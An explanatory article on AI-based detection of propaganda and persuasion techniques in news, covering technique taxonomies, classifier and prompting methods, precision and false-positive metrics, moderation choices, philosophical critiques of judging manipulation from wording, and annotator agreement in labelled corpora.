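# Detecting Propaganda and Misleading Persuasion in News with AI: Accuracy, Moderation and False Accusations

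## Propaganda, persuasion and how software looks for them

Propaganda detection is a branch of language technology that uses software to search news articles, speeches and posts for attempts to manipulate their readers. The word propaganda dates from the seventeenth century, when it referred to spreading the Catholic faith, and it took on a negative meaning later. Many researchers now use a definition that the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American body, published in 1938. It defines propaganda as opinion or action "deliberately designed to influence" other people for ends that the communicator has fixed in advance. Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020) adopted this definition in *SemEval-2020 Task 11* for a public contest between detection systems.

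By this definition, propaganda may consist entirely of true statements. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it, and disinformation is misinformation that people spread to deceive.

Everyday use of the word "propaganda" is much looser. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, argue that most people use it for something they reject and others wrongly believe. In a 2018 British poll they cite, about 40% of respondents thought the BBC was biased, with 22% saying it leaned left and 18% saying right. Among left-wing respondents, 41% saw a right-wing bias, and among right-wing respondents, 50% saw a left-wing one.

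Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, found the same problem when they tested ordinary annotators, who were unlikely to call a text propaganda if they shared its views. They instead hired professionals and gave them a list of rhetorical devices to find. Most later work has followed this approach. These devices are persuasion techniques, which some studies call propaganda techniques.

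### Four different targets

"Detecting propaganda" can mean at least four tasks, each needing its own kind of evidence. Suppose a town council has voted to end free school lunches for 1,200 pupils.

| What the system looks for | How it might appear in this story | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim | An article puts the number of pupils at 12,000 | Facts: the council's minutes, school records |
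| A misleading but true report | An article has the right number but omits that a charity will pay for the same lunches | Context: what the writer left out |
| A persuasion technique | An article calls the councillors heartless | Wording: the text itself |
| A covert influence campaign | Forty accounts posing as local parents share an article, and one political consultant runs them all | Origin: who posted, and in what pattern |

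Unlike false claims and covert campaigns, persuasion techniques can be detected from the text alone, which is a large part of their appeal to engineers. To check a claim, a system has to pick out the statement, look for evidence elsewhere and compare the two. To expose a covert campaign, investigators need account records, which platforms hold and outsiders mostly do not, because the article the accounts share might have nothing wrong with it.

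A report can be true and still mislead by selecting favourable facts, a classic propaganda technique known as card stacking. Da San Martino and colleagues left card stacking off their list because they wanted only techniques that an annotator could judge from the article, without comparing it with outside sources. A system built on their list can therefore fail to flag a calmly worded article that leaves out the most important fact.

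The European Commission's research centre separates identifying persuasion techniques from fact-checking. In its annotation handbook, *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques*, Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023) tell annotators that a claim known to be true can still carry a persuasion technique, and forbid them to use outside knowledge when deciding whether it does. Annotators found this rule hard to follow, and those with a background in journalism or fact-checking tended to slip back into checking the claims.

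### The lists of techniques

There is no agreed list of propaganda devices. Listing them became common in the 1930s with a set of seven, and by 2019 Wikipedia had 69. Much of the research on news relies on three lists, each of which extends the one before.

Da San Martino and colleagues listed 18 techniques in 2019. For the 2020 contest, the organisers merged or dropped the rarest and kept 14, so that number also appears in later tests. *Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023) extended the original list to 23 techniques in six groups. A 2025 shared task on Slavic languages added two more, and *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions and examples of all 25. The table uses the newer names.

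| Group | On the list of 18 | Added for the list of 23 | Added for the list of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Name calling, guilt by association, casting doubt | Appeal to hypocrisy, questioning the reputation | |
| Justification | Flag-waving, appeal to authority, appeal to popularity, appeal to fear | Appeal to values | |
| Distraction | Straw man, red herring, whataboutism | | Appeal to pity |
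| Simplification | Causal oversimplification, false dilemma | Consequential oversimplification | False equivalence |
| Call | Conversation killer, slogans | Appeal to time | |
| Manipulative wording | Loaded language, obfuscation, exaggeration or minimisation, repetition | | |

Six of them, in plain words:

- Loaded language: the writer chooses words with a strong emotional charge, good or bad.
- Name calling: the writer pins a label on a person or group, usually an insult but sometimes a compliment.
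- Appeal to fear: the writer argues for or against something by making the reader afraid of it, or of the alternative.
- Appeal to time: the writer argues that the moment to act has come.
- False dilemma: the writer offers two options when there are more.
- Whataboutism: the writer answers a criticism with a counter-accusation and leaves the criticism itself unanswered.

Honest people use all of these techniques. *Detecting framing and persuasion techniques*, on the Commission's Knowledge4Policy website, lists commercials, political speeches and "a friend's convincing argument" as places where persuasion techniques appear. The Commission's handbook illustrates the appeal to time with Martin Luther King's statement in 1963 that now is the time to make real the promises of democracy. The organisers of the 2020 contest illustrate repetition with "I have a dream".

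### A worked example

Here is a neutral sentence about the invented council:

> The council voted on Tuesday to end free school lunches for 1,200 pupils.

And here is a persuasive one about the same vote:

> Heartless councillors voted on Tuesday to snatch lunch from 1,200 hungry children, and unless parents fight back now, the school bus will be next.

An annotator working from the list would mark something like this. Each marked stretch of words is a span.

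| Span | Technique |
|---|---|
| "Heartless councillors" | Name calling |
| "snatch" | Loaded language |
| "unless parents fight back now" | Appeal to time |
| "unless parents fight back now, the school bus will be next" | Appeal to fear |

Two of the spans overlap, which the handbook allows. It also says that frightening words count as an appeal to fear only if the text states or implies what the fear is supposed to justify, which here is the call to fight back. Whether to mark "hungry" is a judgement call, since one annotator might see it as loaded language and another might read it as a plain description of children at noon. The handbook advises leaving the words unmarked in such cases.

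Every factual claim in the persuasive sentence could be true. The vote may have taken place on Tuesday, the number may be right, and the school bus may already be on the agenda for the next meeting. "Heartless" is an opinion, which no record could refute. If the real number of pupils were 900, both sentences would contain the same false claim, but a technique detector would still flag only the persuasive one.

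### How the software works

The older method is to train a model on labelled articles. Engineers start with a language model that has already learned general patterns of English, or of many languages, from a large body of text. They add a small layer that converts the model's internal representation of an article into one score per label. Then they run labelled examples through the model and repeatedly adjust its numerical settings to bring its scores closer to the labels.

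In *Unmasking Propaganda*, Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026) trained their model in two phases. They first trained only the new layer, in five passes over the training articles, and then trained it along with the last layer of the underlying model for one more pass. The corpus had 371 training articles, which is small for the field.

A trained model depends heavily on where its labels came from. Early projects labelled articles by outlet. If a rating service had classed a website as propagandist, every article on it counted as propaganda, without anyone reading it. Da San Martino and colleagues point out that propagandist outlets also publish straight news, partly to gain credibility, and that respected outlets sometimes push an agenda. Piskorski and colleagues (2023) also report earlier researchers' finding that a model trained this way may learn to recognise the publisher instead of the propaganda.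 Having trained people label particular words avoids that problem but takes much more work.

The current approach skips most of the training. The user gives a general language model a text and an instruction (the prompt), and the model writes an answer. Ideally the prompt also defines each technique, but the prompts that Creanga and colleagues print do not. They ask which "of the 14 propaganda techniques" are present in the article, so the model has to rely on whatever it learned about such lists in training. A second version also asks the model to explain each choice.

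The wording of the question also matters. In the Slavic study, Piskorski and colleagues questioned five general models in two ways. They asked whether one particular group of techniques was present in a sentence, yes or no, and separately asked which of the six groups were present. The runs totaled about 55,000 queries.

Some systems combine the two routes. Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026), in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, have a general model write out its reasoning about an article before it marks the propaganda spans. They then show it samples of its reasoning on other articles and let it try again. A new attempt replaces the old one only if its spans are closer to the human labels. After 25 rounds, they put a few of the remaining attempts into the prompt as examples for articles the model has not seen. The method still needs labelled articles,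 but it uses them to select examples rather than to change the model's settings. The researchers want an explanation with each flag because a reader who agrees with a text may mistake its rhetoric for neutral fact. They put the reasoning first because they think an explanation can be trusted only if it helped decide which words the model marked.

### Span, sentence or article

A detector can report its findings at three levels.

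Span-level software marks the exact words that use a propaganda technique. The 2020 contest split this into two tasks, finding the words and then naming the technique. In the 2019 corpus, spans averaged 47 characters, in sentences that averaged about 112.

Sentence-level software predicts whether a sentence contains a technique, and perhaps which one. Researchers usually label a sentence as containing a technique if any part of it has been marked as one, so a single loaded word is enough. The results can look alarming, even when the text comes from elected politicians debating in public. In the Slavic corpus, 50% of the sentences from Bulgarian parliamentary debates and 46% of those from Polish ones contained at least one technique, though the researchers had picked controversial topics.

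Two different outputs for whole articles go by the same name. One is a list of techniques. GATE Cloud's *Multilingual Persuasion Technique Classifier*, a public tool from the University of Sheffield, reports which of the 23 techniques occur anywhere in a document and can also point to sentences. The other is a single label, "propaganda" or "not propaganda". *When Agents Persuade* (2026) describes a system of each type: a sentence-level detector for six techniques and a separate document classifier trained on labels derived from each document's outlet.

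Classifying an article as propaganda by counting the techniques in it requires someone to choose a cutoff, because the list of techniques doesn't include one. The 536 articles in the 2020 corpus contain 8,981 marked spans, or nearly 17 each. Most of the articles came from outlets with a reputation for propaganda, so ordinary news should have fewer, but an opinion column could easily contain several.

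### Measuring the errors

Researchers score a detector by comparing its answers with gold labels, the final human labels for the same texts. Suppose a detector judges 100 articles, 10 of which really are propaganda.

| | Propaganda | Not propaganda | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all articles that really are propaganda: 10 of 100, or 10%.
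- Recall is the share of the propaganda that the detector flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 8 of 17, or 47%.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent articles that the detector flags: 9 of 90, or 10%.
- F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here comes to 59%.

The false positive rate is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong. In this table the detector flags one innocent article in ten, but more than half of its flags (9 of 17) fall on innocent articles. A writer who wants to know the risk of being wrongly flagged needs the false positive rate, while a moderator reviewing a flagged article needs precision, the share of flags that are correct.

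Most studies in this field report F1, which does not count the 81 innocent articles that the detector correctly left unflagged. If there were 8,100 of them instead, F1 would still be 59%, but the false positive rate would fall to about 0.1%. Readers therefore cannot work out from F1 alone how often a detector flags innocent articles.

Most detectors score each article and flag those above a threshold. A higher threshold generally means fewer false accusations but more missed propaganda.

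A detector may mark only roughly the right words, so Afroz and colleagues give partial credit when scoring spans. For precision, they measure what fraction of each marked span matches a gold span, and for recall, what fraction of each gold span the system marked. If a system marked "snatch lunch from 1,200 hungry children" and the gold span was only "snatch", its recall on that span would be 100% and its precision one sixth, counted in words.

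### What a platform can do with a flag

A flag does nothing until somebody acts on it. Content moderation is a platform's choice of what to do with the things its users post, and for a flagged article there are five main options:

- Remove it, so that nobody can see it.
- Demote it, so that it stays up but the platform recommends it to fewer people.
- Label it, with a warning or a link to further information.
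- Send it to a person, who reads it and decides.
- Do nothing, or merely log the flag for later study.

A wrong flag harms the writer differently in each case. After a removal, the writer will probably notice and may be able to appeal. Demotion is harder to notice because the writer sees only a smaller audience. A label leaves the article in place but shows the accusation to every reader. Human reviewers can catch the mistake before any of this happens if they have time to read the articles the detector flags. With the detector in the table, they would read 17 articles to find the 8 that were flagged correctly.

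## Conceptual arguments: can wording alone show manipulation?

A technique detector reads words, while the usual definitions of propaganda concern what somebody was trying to do. That gap gives rise to a short argument:

1. A text is propaganda only if somebody designed it to serve an end fixed in advance, usually as part of a planned effort.
2. The words of a text show neither the end nor the plan.
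3. Therefore the words alone cannot show that a text is propaganda.

The first premise has wide support. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis's definition of propaganda required both deliberate design and predetermined ends. Jowett and O'Donnell (2015), in *Propaganda & Persuasion*, define propaganda as a "deliberate, systematic attempt" to shape what people perceive, think and do, so that they respond as the propagandist wants. They say propaganda uses the methods of persuasion but has a different purpose, because persuasion tries to satisfy the needs of both sides. Some definitions also mention technique. A 1989 definition given in the University of Illinois' *What is Propaganda?* refers to irrational and often unethical methods, but it too requires a conscious attempt guided by a predetermined end.

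The French thinker Jacques Ellul held that nearly all biased messages in a society are propagandistic, even when the bias is unconscious. If he was right, a detector would not need evidence of the writer's intent. But the label would cover much of what people publish, and it would give moderators no reason to treat one article differently from another.

The second premise is too strong as it stands, because many texts announce their purpose. An editorial headed "Vote no on Tuesday" plainly aims to move readers towards an end the writer chose beforehand, so it meets the Institute's definition, as does a charity appeal. The Institute's staff ran into this difficulty in 1937, when its director, Clyde Miller, drafted a definition under which anyone who expresses an opinion is a propagandist. The historian Charles Beard, a board member, wrote in the margin, "My God—So is science then!" *Glittering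 Generalities* (Bauer, 2024) recounts the exchange from the Institute's papers.

Wording can show that a writer wants to persuade, as honest advocates also do, but not whether the writer is deceiving anyone or working to somebody else's plan. A worried parent could have written the invented sentence about school lunches, with its warning that "unless parents fight back now, the school bus will be next", but so could the political consultant who runs forty accounts in the names of local parents. Because the two texts would be identical, anyone judging by the words alone would have to give them the same label.

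Jowett and O'Donnell judge propaganda by more than its wording. Their plan for analysing it has ten parts, including the campaign's purpose, its historical context, the propagandist's identity, the organisation's structure and the audience's reaction. Only one part, on special techniques, comes close to what an annotator marks in an article. They write that finding out the purpose takes "considerable investigation".

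### The Institute for Propaganda Analysis and its critics

Americans tried to detect propaganda by its wording long before there was software for it. Miller, a journalist who taught at Columbia University's Teachers College, set up the Institute in 1937 with money from Edward Filene, a department-store owner. Its second newsletter, the Institute for Propaganda Analysis' *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937), taught readers seven devices:

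- Name calling: giving a bad name to whatever the audience is supposed to reject.
- Glittering generalities: tying a cause to words such as "freedom" and "progress".
- Transfer: borrowing the prestige of a flag or a church.
- Testimonial: having somebody endorse the product or policy.
- Plain folks: posing as an ordinary neighbour, like the candidate who pitches hay for the newspapermen.
- Card stacking: arranging, distorting or leaving out facts.
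- Band wagon: urging people to join in because everybody else has.

The list was very popular in schools. Sproule (2001), in *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices*, gives an estimate that a million schoolchildren were using the Institute's approach within a few years. Pupils at a Bronx high school wrote a play called "Snow White and the Seven Propaganda Devices".

The newsletter also encouraged readers by telling them they could open that day's papers and find examples of all seven devices almost immediately. This points to a weakness in the method, because if every newspaper contains every device, readers learn very little about a newspaper by finding one in it.

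One of the two main charges critics made at the time was that hunting for devices bred cynicism. Members of the Institute's own board wondered whether pupils could learn to label language as propaganda without coming to distrust everything, and the Institute added exercises in which pupils traced where their own opinions had come from. The columnist Max Lerner was much harsher. He accused the Institute of creating a "nation of amateur detectives" who suspected propaganda in every attempt to warn them about the Nazis, and he thought this "universal skepticism" helped Hitler.

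Lerner was himself trying to rally the country, and Sproule reports no study that measured cynicism among the pupils. There are signs that such cynicism existed. The American Historical Association's wartime pamphlet *What Is Propaganda?* (1944) rejects as "absurd" the belief of "some people" that everything in the newspapers and on the radio is propaganda, but it does not show that the seven devices caused this belief. Experimenters of the period instead tested whether the devices protected people from propaganda, and found that they did not reliably do so.

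The other charge was that the devices could not be used to tell good causes from bad ones. The Institute largely agreed. It said in its 1937 newsletter that it did not condemn emotion or assume that every propagandist's ends were bad. In its 1939 book, excerpted in *The Iconography of Propaganda Analysis*, it described "good and bad" propagandists using the same devices. It repeatedly said that citizens would have to judge the ends separately.

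That second judgement needs a standard, and the Institute chose "American principles of democracy". Bauer argues that in practice it equated those principles with its own progressive politics, so that a conservative who disagreed looked like a victim of propaganda. The Institute's staff also used the devices. When Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, called the Institute's work unscientific, Miller replied by naming eminent members of the board, which Bauer classes as transfer.

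Some of the Institute's leaders lost patience with the list. In 1938 Hadley Cantril, a psychologist and then its president, worried that "we are wearing the seven propaganda devices to a frazzle". Beard wanted the Institute to ask who was spreading an idea, who was paying and who expected to gain. The Institute had popularised detecting propaganda by its wording, but by early 1939 its newsletter had mostly dropped the labels and instead reported on particular campaigns, their sources and the motives behind them, although the teaching materials kept the seven devices.

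### The fallacy fork

Philosophers who study bad arguments have run into a similar difficulty. Traditionally, a fallacy is a type of argument that is faulty because of its form. Douglas Walton, who wrote several books on the subject, came to think that many of the traditional fallacies "are not fallacies at all" but arguments that can be reasonable in one setting and open to criticism in another.

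Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) turn this into a dilemma, the "fallacy fork", in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*. One of their examples is the argument that A caused B because B came after A. Suppose somebody eats a wild mushroom and feels sick a few hours later.

On a strict reading, the person reasons that the sickness came after the mushroom, so the mushroom must have caused it. That is clearly invalid, but hardly anybody argues that way. On a looser reading, the person reasons that some mushrooms are poisonous and poison causes nausea, so the mushroom probably caused the sickness. People argue like that all the time, and they are often right. But if the person is prone to airsickness and was on a plane that had just taken off, the same argument is much weaker, even though its form hasn't changed.

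So a strict definition fits almost no real arguments, while a loose one fits many that may be good. A detector that uses a loose definition can find the pattern, but finding it doesn't show whether the argument is good.

Boudry's evidence that clear-cut cases are rare is partly personal. In *The Fallacy Fallacy*, published in Persuasion, he recalls asking students to find fallacies in newspaper articles and political debates. They "turned paranoid" and saw fallacies everywhere, but most of their examples turned out not to be fallacies on a closer look. When he tried the exercise himself, he mostly found nothing. Other people have had the opposite experience. Boudry (2018) reports in *Playing Fallacy “Gotcha!”* that readers met his claim mostly with incredulity, and that the sceptic Steven Novella told him to "spend some time in the trenches".

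The 2019 propaganda corpus allows a rough check of the claim that textbook fallacies are rare, since propaganda should contain many of them. Da San Martino and colleagues counted 15 straw men and 48 red herrings among its 7,485 marked instances, less than 1% in total. This fits the claim, but it is weak evidence because an annotator has to know what the opponent really said to recognise a straw man, and the article may not quote it.

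The same counts show a limit of the fork. Loaded language and name calling account for 51% of the instances, and fallacy theory barely applies to them because neither is an argument. They raise a similar difficulty, though, because a loaded word such as "massacre" is sometimes accurate, so whether a reporter was right to use it depends on what happened.

### Authority, fear and doubt

Three of the techniques on the 2019 list show how this works in news.

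Da San Martino and colleagues define an appeal to authority as claiming that something is true simply because a valid expert supports it, with no other evidence. Much ordinary reporting fits that description, because a short item about an earthquake or a new drug has room for one expert and no data. The annotators marked one passage reporting that a monsignor who had served at the Vatican's mission in Washington confirmed another man's account. If the monsignor was in a position to know, the article was quoting a witness, which is normal reporting.

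Boudry and colleagues list what makes deference to an expert reasonable, including the expert's field and track record and how many other experts agree. They also draw on work by Hahn and Oaksford, who explain the strength of such arguments with probabilities. For an expert's endorsement, the rule is:

odds after the endorsement = odds before it × (chance of endorsement if the claim is true ÷ chance of endorsement if it is false)

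Suppose a newspaper prints "An engineer confirmed that the bridge is safe," and a reader had thought it as likely as not that the bridge was safe. How confident the reader should now be depends on facts about the engineer that the sentence leaves out. If the engineer is independent and would approve 90% of safe bridges and 10% of unsafe ones, the odds go from 1:1 to 9:1, so the reader should be 90% confident. If the engineer works for the builder and would approve any bridge, safe or unsafe, the approval is no evidence of safety and the reader should stay at 50%.

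An appeal to fear can be just as hard to judge from its wording alone. The warning "The river will top the wall tonight. Leave now or you may drown" uses fear to make people leave. It is a public service if the river is rising, but a crime if the writer invented the flood to empty the street for burglars. A reader can find out which by checking the river gauge.

Doubt has the widest definition of the three, "questioning the credibility of someone or something". Da San Martino and colleagues give the example of a candidate asking whether an opponent is ready to be mayor, which is a normal question in an election. Investigative reporters question people's credibility as part of their job. Boudry and colleagues point out that courts let lawyers challenge a witness who shares an interest with the defendant. Readers also have good reason to be wary of a drug trial that the manufacturer paid for.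 Boudry and colleagues also discuss Daryl Bem, a psychologist who published what he took to be evidence of psychic powers. Many sceptics distrusted his results before examining them closely, partly because he was known to be sympathetic to the paranormal. Later attempts to replicate the results failed, and other researchers found serious flaws in his methods.

This doesn't mean that the three techniques are harmless. Tobacco companies could cast doubt on honest cancer research with the same kinds of sentence that reporters could use to cast doubt on the companies, and the label "doubt" would be correct for both.

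### What makes influence wrongful?

Perhaps a detector could avoid the question of purpose by testing for something else that makes influence wrong. Philosophers have proposed several candidates.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* describes ten tactics that Irving might use to get Tonya to do what he wants. Two of them resemble techniques on the propaganda lists: he plays up something she fears about the alternative, and he makes her doubt her own judgement. Each could reasonably count as manipulation, but the descriptions include Irving's aims. For example, he makes her doubt herself *so that* she will rely on him. Without that clause, the description would also roughly fit a friend who tells Tonya she may have misread a contract.

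According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential theory treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to get people to believe, want or feel something that violates what the manipulator thinks are the proper norms. The article rejects this theory. Under the theory, a columnist who tries to terrify readers about a danger he thinks is trivial is manipulating them, but one who writes the same words in honest alarm is not, even if the alarm is mistaken. Detecting manipulation therefore requires knowing what the writer believed, which is at least as hard to find out as the writer's purpose.

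In *How Propaganda Works* (2015), the philosopher Jason Stanley argues that propaganda can be true and that people can spread it sincerely, because they may hold a flawed ideology without knowing it. He focuses on its relation to political ideals rather than on the writer's beliefs. Positive propaganda strengthens democratic ideals, while demagogic propaganda typically presents itself as an embodiment of them. A detector would therefore have to determine whether an appeal to fairness, for example, really served fairness, not whether the writer was lying. People argue about such questions for decades, and Stanley expects that it will often be unclear at the time whether a contribution to public debate is propaganda.

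In *The Defectiveness of Propaganda*, Bonard, Contesi and Marques object to the idea of positive propaganda, holding that the word in its main current sense always names something bad. If they are right, labelling a text "propaganda" always criticises it, whereas on Stanley's view somebody could call a public campaign propaganda and mean it as praise.

*Telling Propaganda from Legitimate Political Persuasion* (Godber and Origgi, 2023) offers the account that would best suit a text-based detector. It classifies rhetorical strategies by two tests: whether they sufficiently engage people's ability to deliberate, and whether they work against people's interest in knowing the truth. Software could make some progress on the first test by checking whether an article gives reasons or merely repeats a slogan. The second test depends on what is true and what readers need to know, so it requires information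 from outside the text. Godber and Origgi also accept that the boundary between propaganda and legitimate persuasion is not always sharp in practice.

### What the writer left out

Card stacking, which the Institute called the "hardest to detect" device, may be the most serious gap in wording-based detection. The Institute wrote in its newsletter that people miss it either because the propagandist does it skilfully or because they lack the information needed to expose it. Da San Martino and colleagues dropped card stacking from their annotators' task because it needs outside sources, but readers still face that difficulty.

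A technique detector marks nothing in a calm article that leaves the charity out of the school-lunch story. If an angry columnist tells readers about the charity but calls the councillors heartless for relying on it, the detector flags the column, even though its readers know more about the lunches than readers of the calm article do. The problem also occurs in real news, and researchers have measured the effect of vaccine stories that were true but misleading.

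Longer lists of techniques do not solve this problem. Menzner and Leidner describe 38 types of bias, each of which has to be recognisable from a sentence or a short passage. Their list leaves out bias that comes from burying facts in the middle of an article or from covering a topic too much or too little.

Even some techniques on the 2019 list seem to require outside knowledge. To say that a writer has exaggerated, an annotator has to know how big the thing really is. A dilemma is false only if there are other options, and a causal explanation is too simple only if there were other causes. The definition of obfuscation refers to "deliberately unclear words", so it again depends on the writer's intent. Annotators who stick to the text can judge whether a sentence sounds exaggerated or muddled, and they may often be right. But the claim that all 18 techniques can be judged from the article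 alone is much more convincing for loaded language than for these.

Omission is also hard to define. Every article leaves out nearly everything, so a missing fact counts as an omission only if it would change what a reasonable reader concludes and the writer could have found it. If the charity made its offer the day after publication, the calm article was complete when it appeared.

### Replies in defence of detection

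The best defence of technique detectors is that naming a technique describes a text without accusing its author. Menzner and Leidner take roughly this view. They say bias and propaganda differ in the writer's intention, which they admit is not always easy to infer, and they concentrate on the techniques the two share. They point out that polio vaccination campaigns often relied on emotional appeals. In their terms, such an appeal is a form of bias and becomes propaganda when used deliberately, even for a good cause. Calling it propaganda therefore does not settle whether it was justified.

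This reply works well for a modest label. If a tool highlights "snatch" and displays "loaded language", the columnist can accept the description and defend the word. It works less well for "intentional vagueness", which is itself an accusation. And it fails when someone uses the techniques to classify the whole article. Da San Martino and colleagues take that step when they suggest that a system could show users why it predicted an article to be propagandistic. Jowett and O'Donnell observe that calling a message propaganda suggests something negative and dishonest. A researcher may intend the word neutrally, but the article's writer has reason to take it as an accusation.

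Another defence is that a pattern across many articles can reveal a purpose that may not be visible in any one of them. Suppose a website mentions migrants 300 times in a year, always in stories about crime. Chance is a poor explanation for that, so the pattern is evidence of purpose. This fits Jowett and O'Donnell's advice to study propaganda over time. But the pattern does not distinguish a hidden campaign from an openly held conviction. A local paper that opposes the lunch cuts in forty consecutive issues is also being deliberate and systematic, and many people would call that good campaigning journalism. Stronger evidence would be a record of payments, or the same odd phrase appearing on the same morning in ten outlets that claim to be unconnected, but investigators would then be relying on origin as well as wording. Even a pattern that reveals a website's purpose does not prove that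 any particular article on it is propaganda, which is the weakness of labelling articles by their outlet.

Finally, a model that can search the web could check the calm article about lunches against the council's minutes, find the charity's offer and point out that the article left it out. This is probably the most promising answer to card stacking, and it is consistent with the original argument, because the model relies on evidence from outside the article. The model would still have to decide which missing facts matter, and the council's supporters and opponents are likely to disagree about that. It also could not find unpublished facts, such as an offer the charity made only in a private email.

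## Annotation studies: how far trained readers agree

If an article's wording is enough to show which persuasion techniques it contains, two trained people who read it separately should mark nearly the same words. Researchers check this agreement whenever they build a labelled corpus, because labels that depend on the reader are of little use.

Raw agreement can mislead because two people who were guessing would also agree some of the time. Suppose two readers sort 100 articles into "propaganda" and "not propaganda", each putting half in each pile, and they agree on 80. They would have agreed on about 50 by tossing coins. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (80 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than guessing.

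Gamma is a similar measure for tasks in which readers also have to find the spans. It falls when readers mark different words and when they give the same words different labels, so a gamma of 0.6 does not mean the same thing as a kappa of 0.6.

### The Propaganda Techniques Corpus

The Propaganda Techniques Corpus, which Da San Martino and colleagues built in 2019, has 451 articles from 48 outlets. Of these, 372 came from 13 outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check had classed as propagandistic, and one of those outlets, Freedom Outpost, supplied 133. The corpus is therefore good evidence about a few websites, but weaker evidence about ordinary news.

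The researchers hired a professional annotation company for two reasons. In preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures, ordinary annotators had tended to overlook propaganda they agreed with, and the 18 definitions take a long time to learn. The company's staff followed a flowchart and were instructed to mark as few words as possible and to "try to distance yourself" from the article's content. The researchers did not measure whether the professionals distanced themselves any better than ordinary annotators had.

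In a trial, four annotators marked six articles independently. Their agreement, measured by gamma, was 0.34 for the spans alone and 0.31 when the technique also had to match. The researchers considered this low, so they set up two teams, each with two annotators and a consolidator, and gave each team about 220 articles. The two annotators marked every article separately, then met the consolidator to discuss all the instances and settle on the gold labels. The whole job took 395 hours, or about 53 minutes of labour per article.

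| Gamma agreement | Spans only | Spans and technique |
|---|---|---|
| First team, between its two annotators | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Second team, between its two annotators | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Each of the four annotators with the final labels | 0.42 to 0.76 | 0.39 to 0.74 |

Before they talked, the annotators agreed no better than in the trial. The figures in the last row are higher partly because the annotators helped write the final labels. The teams worked on different articles, so the figures cannot show whether the second team would have settled on the same labels as the first.

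### Missing a technique and misnaming it

Annotators fairly rarely marked the same passage but named different techniques, so such cases explain little of the low agreement. One annotator might call "snatch" loaded language, for example, and the other exaggeration. Requiring the technique to match lowered gamma by only 0.06 in each team.

Far more often, one annotator marked something that the other had not. After discussion, the teams kept 5,921 of these 11,122 marks, or 53%. Da San Martino and colleagues conclude that the disagreements generally arose because one annotator had missed an instance.

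The teams accepted 53% of the marks that only one annotator had made, and in those cases "missed" is the right word for what the other annotator did. They dropped the other 47%, agreeing with the annotator who had marked nothing. The teams kept 70% of one annotator's solo marks but only 31% of another's, although both had the same definitions and flowchart.

The final corpus has 7,485 instances, so roughly four in five of its gold labels were initially marked by only one of two professionals. A columnist whose sentence carries one of those labels could fairly point out that a trained reader had read the article and found no propaganda in that sentence.

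Agreement looks better when annotators don't have to find the spans themselves. For *BanglaRhet* (2026), a corpus of political speech in Bangla, two of the researchers gave each pre-divided segment one main label from a short list. On 500 random segments, their kappa was 0.67 for rhetorical techniques and 0.71 for persuasion techniques. They had first worked through a pilot sample together until their disagreements stabilised, which will also have helped.

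Naming the technique can still be very hard when the list is long. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025) took 355 tweets that other people had labelled as propaganda about the war in Ukraine and asked three annotators to pick the most important of 14 techniques in each. All three agreed on 7.6% of the tweets. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and works with more than two annotators, was 0.12.

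Sorting the tweets into three broad groups raised alpha only to 0.21. At least two of the three annotators chose the same group for 88% of tweets, compared with the 78% expected if all three had picked at random among equally likely groups. Many tweets contained several techniques, so the annotators had to rank the techniques as well as name them.

In a second round, a language model suggested spans and labels to the annotators. Alpha for the 14 techniques rose to 0.59, and the average time per tweet fell from 152 seconds to 41. The higher agreement does not necessarily mean the labelling improved, because people who read the same suggestions will agree more whether or not the suggestions are right. The second round also used a different sample and one new annotator, and the other two had already had practice. Sahitaj and colleagues warn that annotators may rely too heavily on the model.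 If they do, a similar model's score against the resulting labels will partly reflect its similarity to the model that suggested them.

### Techniques in ordinary political speech

Two native speakers annotated each document in Piskorski and colleagues' Slavic corpus, and a curator checked and corrected their annotations. The table shows how many sentences contained at least one of the 25 techniques.

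| Material | Sentences | With a technique | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian parliamentary debates | 4,984 | 2,491 | 50.0% |
| Polish parliamentary debates | 4,515 | 2,092 | 46.3% |
| Russian posts on Telegram | 2,074 | 1,218 | 58.7% |

The share was about 24% in the test set of Da San Martino and colleagues' Propaganda Techniques Corpus. Taken at face value, these figures mean that members of parliament use these techniques about twice as often as a set of mostly propagandist websites does.

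The comparison is rough because the Slavic list is longer, different people did the marking, and it sets speeches against news articles. The contentious topics included military aid to Ukraine in the Bulgarian debates and abortion in the Polish ones, and the researchers say the material does not represent any country's politics. Debates on less contentious topics, such as fishing quotas, would probably produce lower numbers. But platforms would most want to use a detector on contentious topics, where normal democratic argument apparently contains a technique in every second sentence.

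The Slavic annotators had the most trouble with whataboutism, red herrings, straw men, false equivalence, oversimplification and deliberate vagueness. Several of these depend on what someone said much earlier in the debate.

The Indian corpus of Afroz and colleagues has 3,922 spans in 1,266 articles about the disputes over India's citizenship law and the farmers' protests. That is about three spans per article, compared with about 17 in the Propaganda Techniques Corpus. Nine annotators with differing political views labeled the articles. They first went through rounds of practice and discussion until their agreement was satisfactory.

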